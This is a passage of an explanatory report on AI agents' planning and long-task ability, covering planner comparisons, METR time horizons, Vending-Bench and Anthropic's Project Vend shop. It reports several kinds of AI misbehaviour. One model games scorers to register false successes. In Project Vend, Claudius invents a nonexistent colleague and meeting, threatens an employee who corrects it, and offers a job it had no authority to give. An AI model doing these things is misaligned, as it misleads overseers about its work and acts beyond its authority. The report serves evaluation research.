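The most demanding test so far compares language models with the programs that planning researchers build. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, since revised to include a 2026 model, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking, elevator scheduling, truck delivery, and Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which a player pushes boxes. They generated 45 new problems for each domain, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest block-stacking problem has 477 blocks, compared with five in the standard PlanBench set.

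Each model received the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A validator called VAL then checked the plan but gave the model no feedback, so the model produced any valid plan without the checker's help. The lack of feedback matters because Kambhampati had always accepted that a model working with an external checker could produce good plans.

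The comparison planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
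| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025 without reasoning training, performed as Kambhampati said language models would, solving a few problems with their ordinary names and none when the names were disguised. GPT-5, released four months later with reasoning training, solved ten times as many with ordinary names and kept about three-quarters of that score when the names were disguised. Several plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. A model that made one mistake per thousand steps on average would complete a plan of that length without error less than one time in five.

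Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more of the 360 problems than the planner Scorpion Maidu, with a single attempt at each, and its lead depends on which domains the researchers included. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without that domain, the planner leads by 211 to 201. The planners also remained well ahead on the elevator problems and on planetary rovers, where Gemini solved 16 problems and LAMA 34. The study supports rough parity between Gemini and the planners, which is still a large improvement on GPT-3.5's score of zero.

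The scoring also favors the models, because any valid plan counts, however wasteful. On block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch. That always works, but it can take many more moves than necessary, which matters in uses such as delivery, where extra trips burn fuel. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

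The computing resources were also unequal. The planners ran on one processor core and often finished in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. With a larger allowance, the planners would presumably have solved more problems, though perhaps not many more, because the search grows so steeply with problem size. A planner is still the better choice for a problem already written in PDDL. The comparison is relevant to what language models can do, regardless of the computing resources they need.

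A more serious worry is that Gemini recognized the puzzles despite the disguise. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it consistently identified the underlying puzzle in four domains (the block, floor-painting, Sokoban and truck problems) and never in the other four. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the structure of a grid with things to push. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have hurt it more in the domains it never identified. Its score fell from 141 to 134 in those domains and from 104 to 97 in the four it did identify. The equal loss of seven problems is hard to reconcile with the idea that its success came mostly from memory of familiar puzzles. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model may use a resemblance that its written reasoning never mentions.

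### The sliding-tile puzzle

In November 2025 a much smaller study, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested four models on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid into order. No position needs more than 31 moves. The models could not run code, and they attempted the same 50 positions with three different prompts, one of which showed them how to search step by step.

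That prompt produced the best first-attempt result, with GPT-5 solving 30% of positions when reasoning was on. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one position with the plainest prompt and none with the other two. Most failures came from illegal moves, which suggests that the models lost track of where the tiles were. Schepanowski and Ling then let the models continue from the last legal position for up to three more attempts, and told them what mistake they had made and how long the shortest solution was. GPT-5 then solved 68%, using an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per success.

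In a final experiment, a program listed the legal moves and the model only had to choose one at each step, for at most 50 moves. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5 returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the run. The list made the task easier, but the setup also made it harder, because each choice was a new request that showed only the current board and the previous move. The model could not carry a plan from one move to the next or see which positions it had already visited. A planner that solved the whole puzzle afresh at every request would still have succeeded, because each move would have shortened the remaining solution. The models evidently chose moves that looked reasonable individually but led back to earlier positions instead.

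Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies. It solved 142 of the 360 disguised competition problems but almost none of the sliding-tile positions in the 8-puzzle, so the studies disagree mostly because their tasks differ. Corrêa and colleagues observed that models excel where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in the sandwich problems. There a model can find a routine and reuse it. The 8-puzzle has no such easy routine, and a tile moved into place often has to move out again. This doesn't explain why the models did badly on the rover problems, which also look repetitive.

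The 8-puzzle study tested only 50 positions in one domain, as Schepanowski and Ling acknowledge, and it predates Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a model that handles a 200-step plan in one domain may fail at a 20-step plan in another. For someone deciding whether to trust an agent with an unfamiliar job, this unevenness matters at least as much as the average score.

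### Kambhampati's revised claim

Kambhampati's view of reasoning models has changed more than once. In September 2024 he and his colleagues described earlier language models as approximate retrievers and thought o1 was fundamentally different because it had "been trained to be an approximate reasoner". They left open the question in their title, whether large reasoning models could plan.

By April 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues were arguing that a model such as R1 has the same architecture as an ordinary language model and produces each token in the same way, differing only in its later training. They allowed that systems which search through many candidate answers before replying are different. They argued that, over many rounds, reasoning training turns answers that once needed a checker into answers the model can retrieve. The method works only if the model sometimes guesses correctly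 before this training, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. They concluded that reasoning models are "better generators", which propose correct plans more often but still need a checker, and said it was unresolved whether such models had moved beyond retrieval.

In July 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models contain "no extra magic", though he did not deny their achievements and called the present "wondrous times". He placed what they do between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the long reasoning text a model writes is a kind of mumbling that jogs its memory, and the meaning of the text hardly matters. In 2025 his laboratory had found that replacing correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text did not reduce a model's performance on a formal task. He believes a reasoning model can follow steps only up to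 a limit, its "inference horizon". He thinks Apple's study exposed this limit and that newer models have extended it unevenly.

This is a claim about mechanism, and the competition results cannot settle it. Corrêa and colleagues measured whether plans were valid, and Kambhampati now says little about how many valid plans to expect. If the horizon moves outward with each new model, almost any score is compatible with his account. Testing that account would require predicting where a particular model's horizon lies, perhaps from the sizes of the problems it was trained on, and then looking for failures just beyond it. Companies do not publish that information for their leading models, but a researcher could do the experiment by training a small model.

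The older claim, that language models cannot plan by themselves, is easier to judge, but the answer depends on whether reasoning models count as language models. Kambhampati at first separated the two and later blurred the distinction. If reasoning models are language models with more training, as he now holds, Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample to what he wrote in 2024, at least for plans that need only be valid. If they are a new kind of system, the claim still holds for models such as GPT-4.1 but has little bearing on agents built around reasoning models. He could still reply that planning requires a guarantee of correctness, which no language model gives. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a validator would not know which ones.

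## Measuring the longest task an agent can finish

METR's time horizons compare tasks by how long they take people, which is close to what critics mean by "long" when they say that agents fail on long tasks. Researchers can make a planning puzzle harder one disk or block at a time because its moves can be counted, but most jobs that people would give an agent have no such count.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

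METR starts with tasks that a program can score. Its original set had 170, almost all about software. Of these, 66 take a person a few seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. One of the longer tasks is to write code that matches up payments arriving at different times in different currencies and time zones. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

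METR pays people with the right skills to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, several times each, and marks every run as a success or a failure. An agent tends to succeed where people finish quickly and to fail where they take long, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, and h and β are the values that make the curve fit best. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, while β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/β). For example, if h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

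Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish, not how long the model works. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in far less time. The figure applies only to tasks like those in METR's set, so it doesn't mean the model can do half of everything that takes a person 12 hours.

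### From minutes to hours

METR has changed its measurements twice since 2025, so sources may give different figures for the same model. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks and different testing software. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, because some old models were no longer available and others would have needed a new scaffold. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table shows 50% horizons at each stage.

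| Model | Released | Original tasks | New tasks, as first calculated | New tasks, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 3.5 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
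| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 14.5 hours | about 12 hours |

The figures in the last column come from journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements beyond that point.

The doubling time depends a good deal on the year the trend line starts. The original study found about seven months for models released since 2019. In January 2026 METR calculated 196 days over the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These figures suggest that progress sped up, but the 89-day estimate depends most on the newest models, which METR measures least precisely.

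The measurements had become imprecise by the time METR tested Opus 4.6, which it estimated at 14.5 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the set. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

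A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that the curve nearly guarantees steady growth, because any new model that solves one more task will land on the trend. The argument has some merit at the top of the scale, where a single task matters as much as Becker said. But a model's horizon rises only if it solves more tasks or longer ones, so the line would have gone flat if new models had stopped improving in 2024.

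### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. An agent cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the job as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. The horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, if they counted as successes.

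This large difference comes from how the fitted curve behaves near the edge of the data. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours. When a model passes most of them, the data contain too few failures to show where its success rate drops to one half, so the curve puts the horizon far beyond any task the model attempted. Reclassifying a modest number of runs on long tasks can then multiply the estimated horizon.

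The larger number doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol could do for an employer, who needs the work done rather than a high score. The smaller one may be too low, because the model might have been able to finish honestly some of the tasks it cheated on. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

### Human time as a yardstick

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that had gone into the tasks but called human time an arbitrary measure of difficulty. The time it takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, while the time it takes to answer a question depends on the question, the person's knowledge and the tools at hand. They thought one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that takes them 20 minutes, and find that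 GPT-4 got half of each right. As another example, they noted that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

The skeptics are right that the number of minutes depends on the choice of tasks, and GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on tasks of about two hours support them. But that does not make the trend meaningless. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would complete it. Even if the unit is arbitrary, the measure can still show that one model gets much further than another on the same tasks. It cannot show that a model can do anything a person can do in three hours, though many readers took it that way.

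Marcus and Davis also complained that METR had tested only software tasks, while people on social media applied the result to thinking in general. They noted that the technical paper was careful on this point, and blamed METR for dropping the paper's qualifications in its blog and posts.

### The 50% bar

A year later, the Mythos result prompted a second criticism. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus argued that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of generative AI. He said the tasks looked too easy for Mythos only at that level, with plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%.

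METR also publishes 80% horizons, which for a while rose much more slowly than the 50% horizons. Citing METR's report, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original tasks, compared with 20 minutes for the best earlier models. Opus 4.5, released about three months after GPT-5, reached 27 minutes. Its 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, so nearly all of the measured progress between the two came on long tasks that the newer model still often failed.

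The bar is low for a practical reason. Estimating a 50% success rate requires a moderate number of tasks, but estimating a 99% rate requires hundreds, and each must be sound. If one task in a hundred has a broken scorer, no agent can legitimately exceed 99%.

The fitted curve still gives a 99% horizon, but there is little reason to believe it. The curve through Opus 4.5's two published points gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while the half-life model would give about 21 minutes and four minutes. Marcus is therefore right that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and the published horizons cannot show whether an agent is dependable enough to work unsupervised.

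### Few people, paid by the hour

METR's scale also depends on the people who did the tasks. For the tasks of a minute or longer that make up most of the scale, METR had 286 successful timings of 97 tasks, about three per task. Nathan Witkin noted in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that the researchers recruited people mainly through their own professional network and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so a person who worked slowly earned more.

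Participants could also earn bonuses for success and speed, which reduce this problem. Suppose a person earns $100 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average, plus $200 for succeeding and another $400 for finishing faster than everyone else. Taking an extra hour unnecessarily would earn them $100 but put the $400 at risk. Someone who saw no chance of being fastest would still have had a reason to take longer, so the bonuses do not fully remove Witkin's worry.

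An error in the human times would affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If people took twice as long as they needed on every task, a four-hour horizon should be two hours, but horizons would still double at the same pace. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error varied with task length. That could happen, for example, because the longest tasks have the fewest timings, or because METR used only successful attempts. People who gave up on a hard task would probably have needed more time than those who finished, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short.

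Witkin's other concern was that models may have seen some answers in training. About 34% of the tasks in the wider collection from which METR drew these 97 have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used and found 11 with public solutions and another 10 in which the tasks themselves were public. If a model had memorized solutions, its measured horizon would overstate its ability, and nobody can tell by how much without new, private tasks.

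### Tidy tasks and messy work

Witkin's strongest evidence comes from METR's original study, which lists ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No task involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources. Few tasks punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

The researchers also rated each task of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of messiness. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argued that this should have been the headline result because the messier tasks are closer to real engineering. The newest models in that comparison date from early 2025, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about current agents. But agents could have improved on both tidy and messy tasks without closing the gap between them.

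There is reason to expect agents to improve faster on benchmarks than on other work. Reasoning training and automatic scoring both work best when a program can check the answer, so the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are also the easiest for developers to train on. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, found a recent acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that work with answers that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

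### The November 2026 update

METR's next revision took up several of these points. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports results on skills useful for AI research, which the rest of the title describes as "getting harder to measure". The update added some tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), much shorter than the original study's seven months but longer than the 89 days METR had calculated in January for models since 2024.

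The models did worse on the more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs.

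The ratings of those designs are hard to interpret. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The article also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness, or if the rating describes a model's typical design by some standard other than whether the staff would use it. Either way, models improved markedly within a year at a task that can't be scored automatically, but their designs were still not good enough for METR's researchers to want them.

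The longer tasks deal with the ceiling that Opus 4.6 and Mythos had reached. The open-ended ones partly answer Witkin's complaint about tidy work and Marcus and Davis's complaint about software, although all of them still involve skills relevant to AI research. Sayash Kapoor, who had doubted agents' reliability, welcomed the change and said that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its own employees assign to agents.

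Using longer tasks doesn't help with the problem of the 50% bar, and it makes the human times harder to establish. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculated that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and he doubted that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of their time. Three attempts, which Witkin thought far too few, would cost at least $24,000 per task. A scale that extends to weeks will probably have to rely on estimates of how long people would take.

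### Whether agents fall apart on long tasks

In March 2025 METR largely agreed with the critics about how agents fail. It found that agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one. The best models at the time completed almost every task that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours.

Eleven months later Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The interval for the longest task it can finish is very wide, but even the low end, five hours, is longer than the tasks at which the models of March 2025 began to fail nearly always. Nobody can reasonably claim that agents can't finish software tasks that take a skilled person several hours. The measurements are imprecise and the human times are in doubt, but these problems are too small to explain the change.

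The weaker claim that agents do worse on longer tasks has held up for every model METR has tested, and it is true of people too. The task length at which agents succeed half the time has grown from minutes to hours, but the length at which they succeed 80% of the time was still only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. A critic who said in 2023 that agents fail on long tasks, without saying how long or how often, could claim to be right about every model in the series.

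The series also leaves out much of what makes a long job difficult. In a project that lasts for months, other people change what they want, money runs out, and a mistake in the first week can cause trouble in the tenth. An agent can finish a 12-hour programming task without facing these problems.

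## Staying on course over long simulations and projects

Running a business involves some of the difficulties that METR's tasks leave out. An order placed today affects what the shop can sell next week, and money spent on the wrong stock is gone. In February 2025 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, made a benchmark out of one of the simplest businesses, a single vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) keeps every step easy, so that a failure would point to trouble sustaining the work over time rather than a lack of skill.

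### A simulated vending machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by email, and a language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A sub-agent stands in for a human helper who stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, weather, season, day of the week and variety of products.

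The score is the agent's net worth at the end: its cash, the cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task played for five hours through a chat window.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
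|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human player on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing. The player did only one run, which cannot show how much human results vary. The player thought bankruptcy was very unlikely no matter how many runs they did, which is plausible but untested.

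Most of the breakdowns began when the agent misread the expected delivery date in a supplier's email as meaning the goods would be there that morning. It told its helper to stock the machine before they had come, and the helper reported an error, where a person would have tried again in the afternoon.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. After that, it answered every prompt to continue by repeating that the business was dead. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, demanded a refund for goods that had arrived, and cut the notice it gave the supplier from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, recovered after hundreds of idle messages, when it noticed the date of an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

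Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. Each agent could save notes but saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so they compared the day this memory filled up with the day sales stopped. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17.

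That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, although its memory took 111 days to fill, and the other eight models give a correlation of 0.81. The higher figure does not prove that full memories cause the failures, though, because a model that spends many messages on each simulated day will take fewer days both to fill its memory and to reach the 2,000-message limit. An experiment with GPT-4o mini is better evidence. Backlund and Petersson gave it memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones, so forgetting can hardly have been the main problem. More often, the agents reached a false conclusion early and then failed to check it. This is the low rate of recovery that makes Miranda's two-state chain end badly.

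### A harder year of business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts the agent in harsher conditions than the first version did. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, trusted wholesalers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A run lasts one simulated year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is scored only on the final bank balance. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. Because the rules and the score both changed, the two versions' dollar figures can't be compared directly.

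The newest scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026. Each score is an average of several runs, and each model started with $500.

| Model | Maker | Bank balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
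| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

In the first version of the test, every leading model used its tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and do not deteriorate. On this test, the claim that agents go off course is still true of weaker models but no longer true of the best ones. Newer releases do not always do better, as Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5.

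An agent can stay on course without running the business well. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the test, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. The figure is a calculation, not an actual score, and it assumes that a good player bargains suppliers down to half price and learns the best mix of products from the first 60 days of sales. If a skilled person took the test and earned $20,000, the leading models would look much closer to human performance than they do now.

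### A real shop

Customers in the simulation cannot talk to the agent. In spring 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the company's chat system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without the agent knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

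The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After a joke request made tungsten cubes popular, Claudius bought a large batch and priced them below cost. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It announced that it would stop offering discounts, but resumed within days.

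The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended. Because Claudius recovered only after inventing the meeting, the recovery probably shouldn't count as the agent finding its own mistake.

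The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported in December, changed both the model and the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 took over the shop. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, a reminder tool, payment links for collecting money before ordering, and a display of what it had paid for each item. It still needed a person's approval to buy anything. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

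Anthropic credits much of the improvement to requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic. A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until the researchers rewrote their prompts. Both ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses, so one was a poor check on the other.

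Customers could still exploit the agents if they tried. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters tested a version in their newsroom, where, according to Futurism, the agent spent its money on a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

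Both kinds of failure look like an agent losing track of its task, but they have different causes. Claudius went back to offering discounts without anyone tricking it. The onion contract and the newsroom purchases happened because people persuaded it, and a longer memory would not have prevented them. Anthropic blames the training that makes its models helpful, which leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

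Andon Labs has since moved to a larger shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a store in San Francisco that the company leased for three years at $7,500 a month. The company gave the Claude-based agent in charge $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. The money would cover about 13 months of rent, so the agent will have to earn the rest by selling goods such as candles and snacks. The founders say they want to learn where the agent fails, not to make a profit.

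### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In Project Vend, people kept telling the agent new things. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated part of that difficulty in a controlled experiment, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took problems that models usually solve when they see the whole question at once, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time.

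In one problem, a boy called Jay wants to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay will take to get ready, and gives the rate, the target and the melting later. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours. When it then learns about the melting, it has to drop that answer and work out the correct one, five hours.

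Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. Average performance was 90% when models received the whole question at once and 65% when they received it in pieces over several turns. Their abstract gives the average drop as 39%, which is more than those two averages imply. To rule out the rewording as the cause, they also tested the pieces joined into a single list. Performance fell even in conversations of only two turns.

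Most of the loss came from a large rise in unreliability, which Laban and colleagues measured as the gap between a model's best and worst simulated conversations on a problem. Aptitude, measured by the best conversations, fell only a little. The models tended to guess the missing details, offer a full answer too soon, and then rely on that answer when later information contradicted it. The vending agents did much the same with their delivery dates.

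The simulated user was itself a language model, and the tested models did not know that more information was coming, so an agent prompted to ask before acting might do better. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what the user means. They report that a scaffold for correcting this misunderstanding recovers much of the lost performance in a range of models. The strongest models that Laban and colleagues tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from early 2025, so their results may not describe agents in late 2026.

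### Whether long tasks make errors more random

An agent that goes wrong may go wrong in the same way every time or in a different way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study from Anthropic, separates the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose the right price for a drink is $2. An agent that always charges $3 has a bias of 1 and no variance. An agent that charges $1 half the time and $3 the other half has no bias and a variance of 1. Both have the same total error. "Error-incoherence" is the study's term for the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

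The distinction matters for safety. A model that consistently pursues the wrong objective makes errors of bias, while errors of variance look more like industrial accidents. The name comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 idea that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe by any single goal.

The main finding partly supports the critics. As the models reasoned and acted for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as the models grew larger.

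An agent can make fewer mistakes even as variance becomes a larger share of its error, though. If training cuts the squared bias from 8 to 0.5 and the variance from 2 to 1.5, total error falls from 10 to 2 while error-incoherence rises from 20% to 75%. Variance is also easier to remove than bias, by voting as MAKER did. For an agent running a shop, the voting has to happen before an order is sent, so the agent could draft the order five times and send the most common version.

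### Software that agents write over days

Software projects give agents a better chance than shops do, because much of the work comes with tests. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described one such project in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for about two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code for a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three processor families.

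The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini put a lot of work into the setup around it. He built the loop that kept starting new sessions, the rules that kept agents from taking the same job, and the tests. Existing compiler test suites helped a great deal, and the finished compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of them.

Because compiling the kernel is one enormous job, all sixteen agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini had GCC, a mature compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and left a random selection to the new compiler. A failure then pointed to a small group of files, and each agent could work on a different bug. This method requires a finished program of the same kind to check against, which few projects have.

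Carlini also listed the compiler's defects. It relied on GCC for the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of compilation, were still faulty. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to overcome some of the limits but could not. The closest the project came to going off course was toward the end, when the program had grown and new features and repairs often broke things that had worked.

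The port of Bun was larger and went faster. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. One engineer, using about 50 agent workflows, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, a job of 535,496 lines. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, which would take more than 13 hours to read at one line a second, so one engineer cannot have checked the work by reading it.

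The checking had to come from elsewhere, which is easier with a port because the old program shows what the new one should do. Tests that run JavaScript through Bun work whichever language Bun itself is written in, but they cannot catch a fault in behaviour that nobody thought to test. A port also skips the part of a long project where people decide what to build, since the old program has already settled that.

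Neither project relied on one model to keep track of everything. In Carlini's scaffold, each session started afresh and learned the state of the work from the files, notes and tests, and this external memory kept the project on course. That is good evidence against the claim that agents cannot complete a large piece of working software, but both results are consistent with the claim that a single model loses track when it works on its own.

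### Failures that nobody sees

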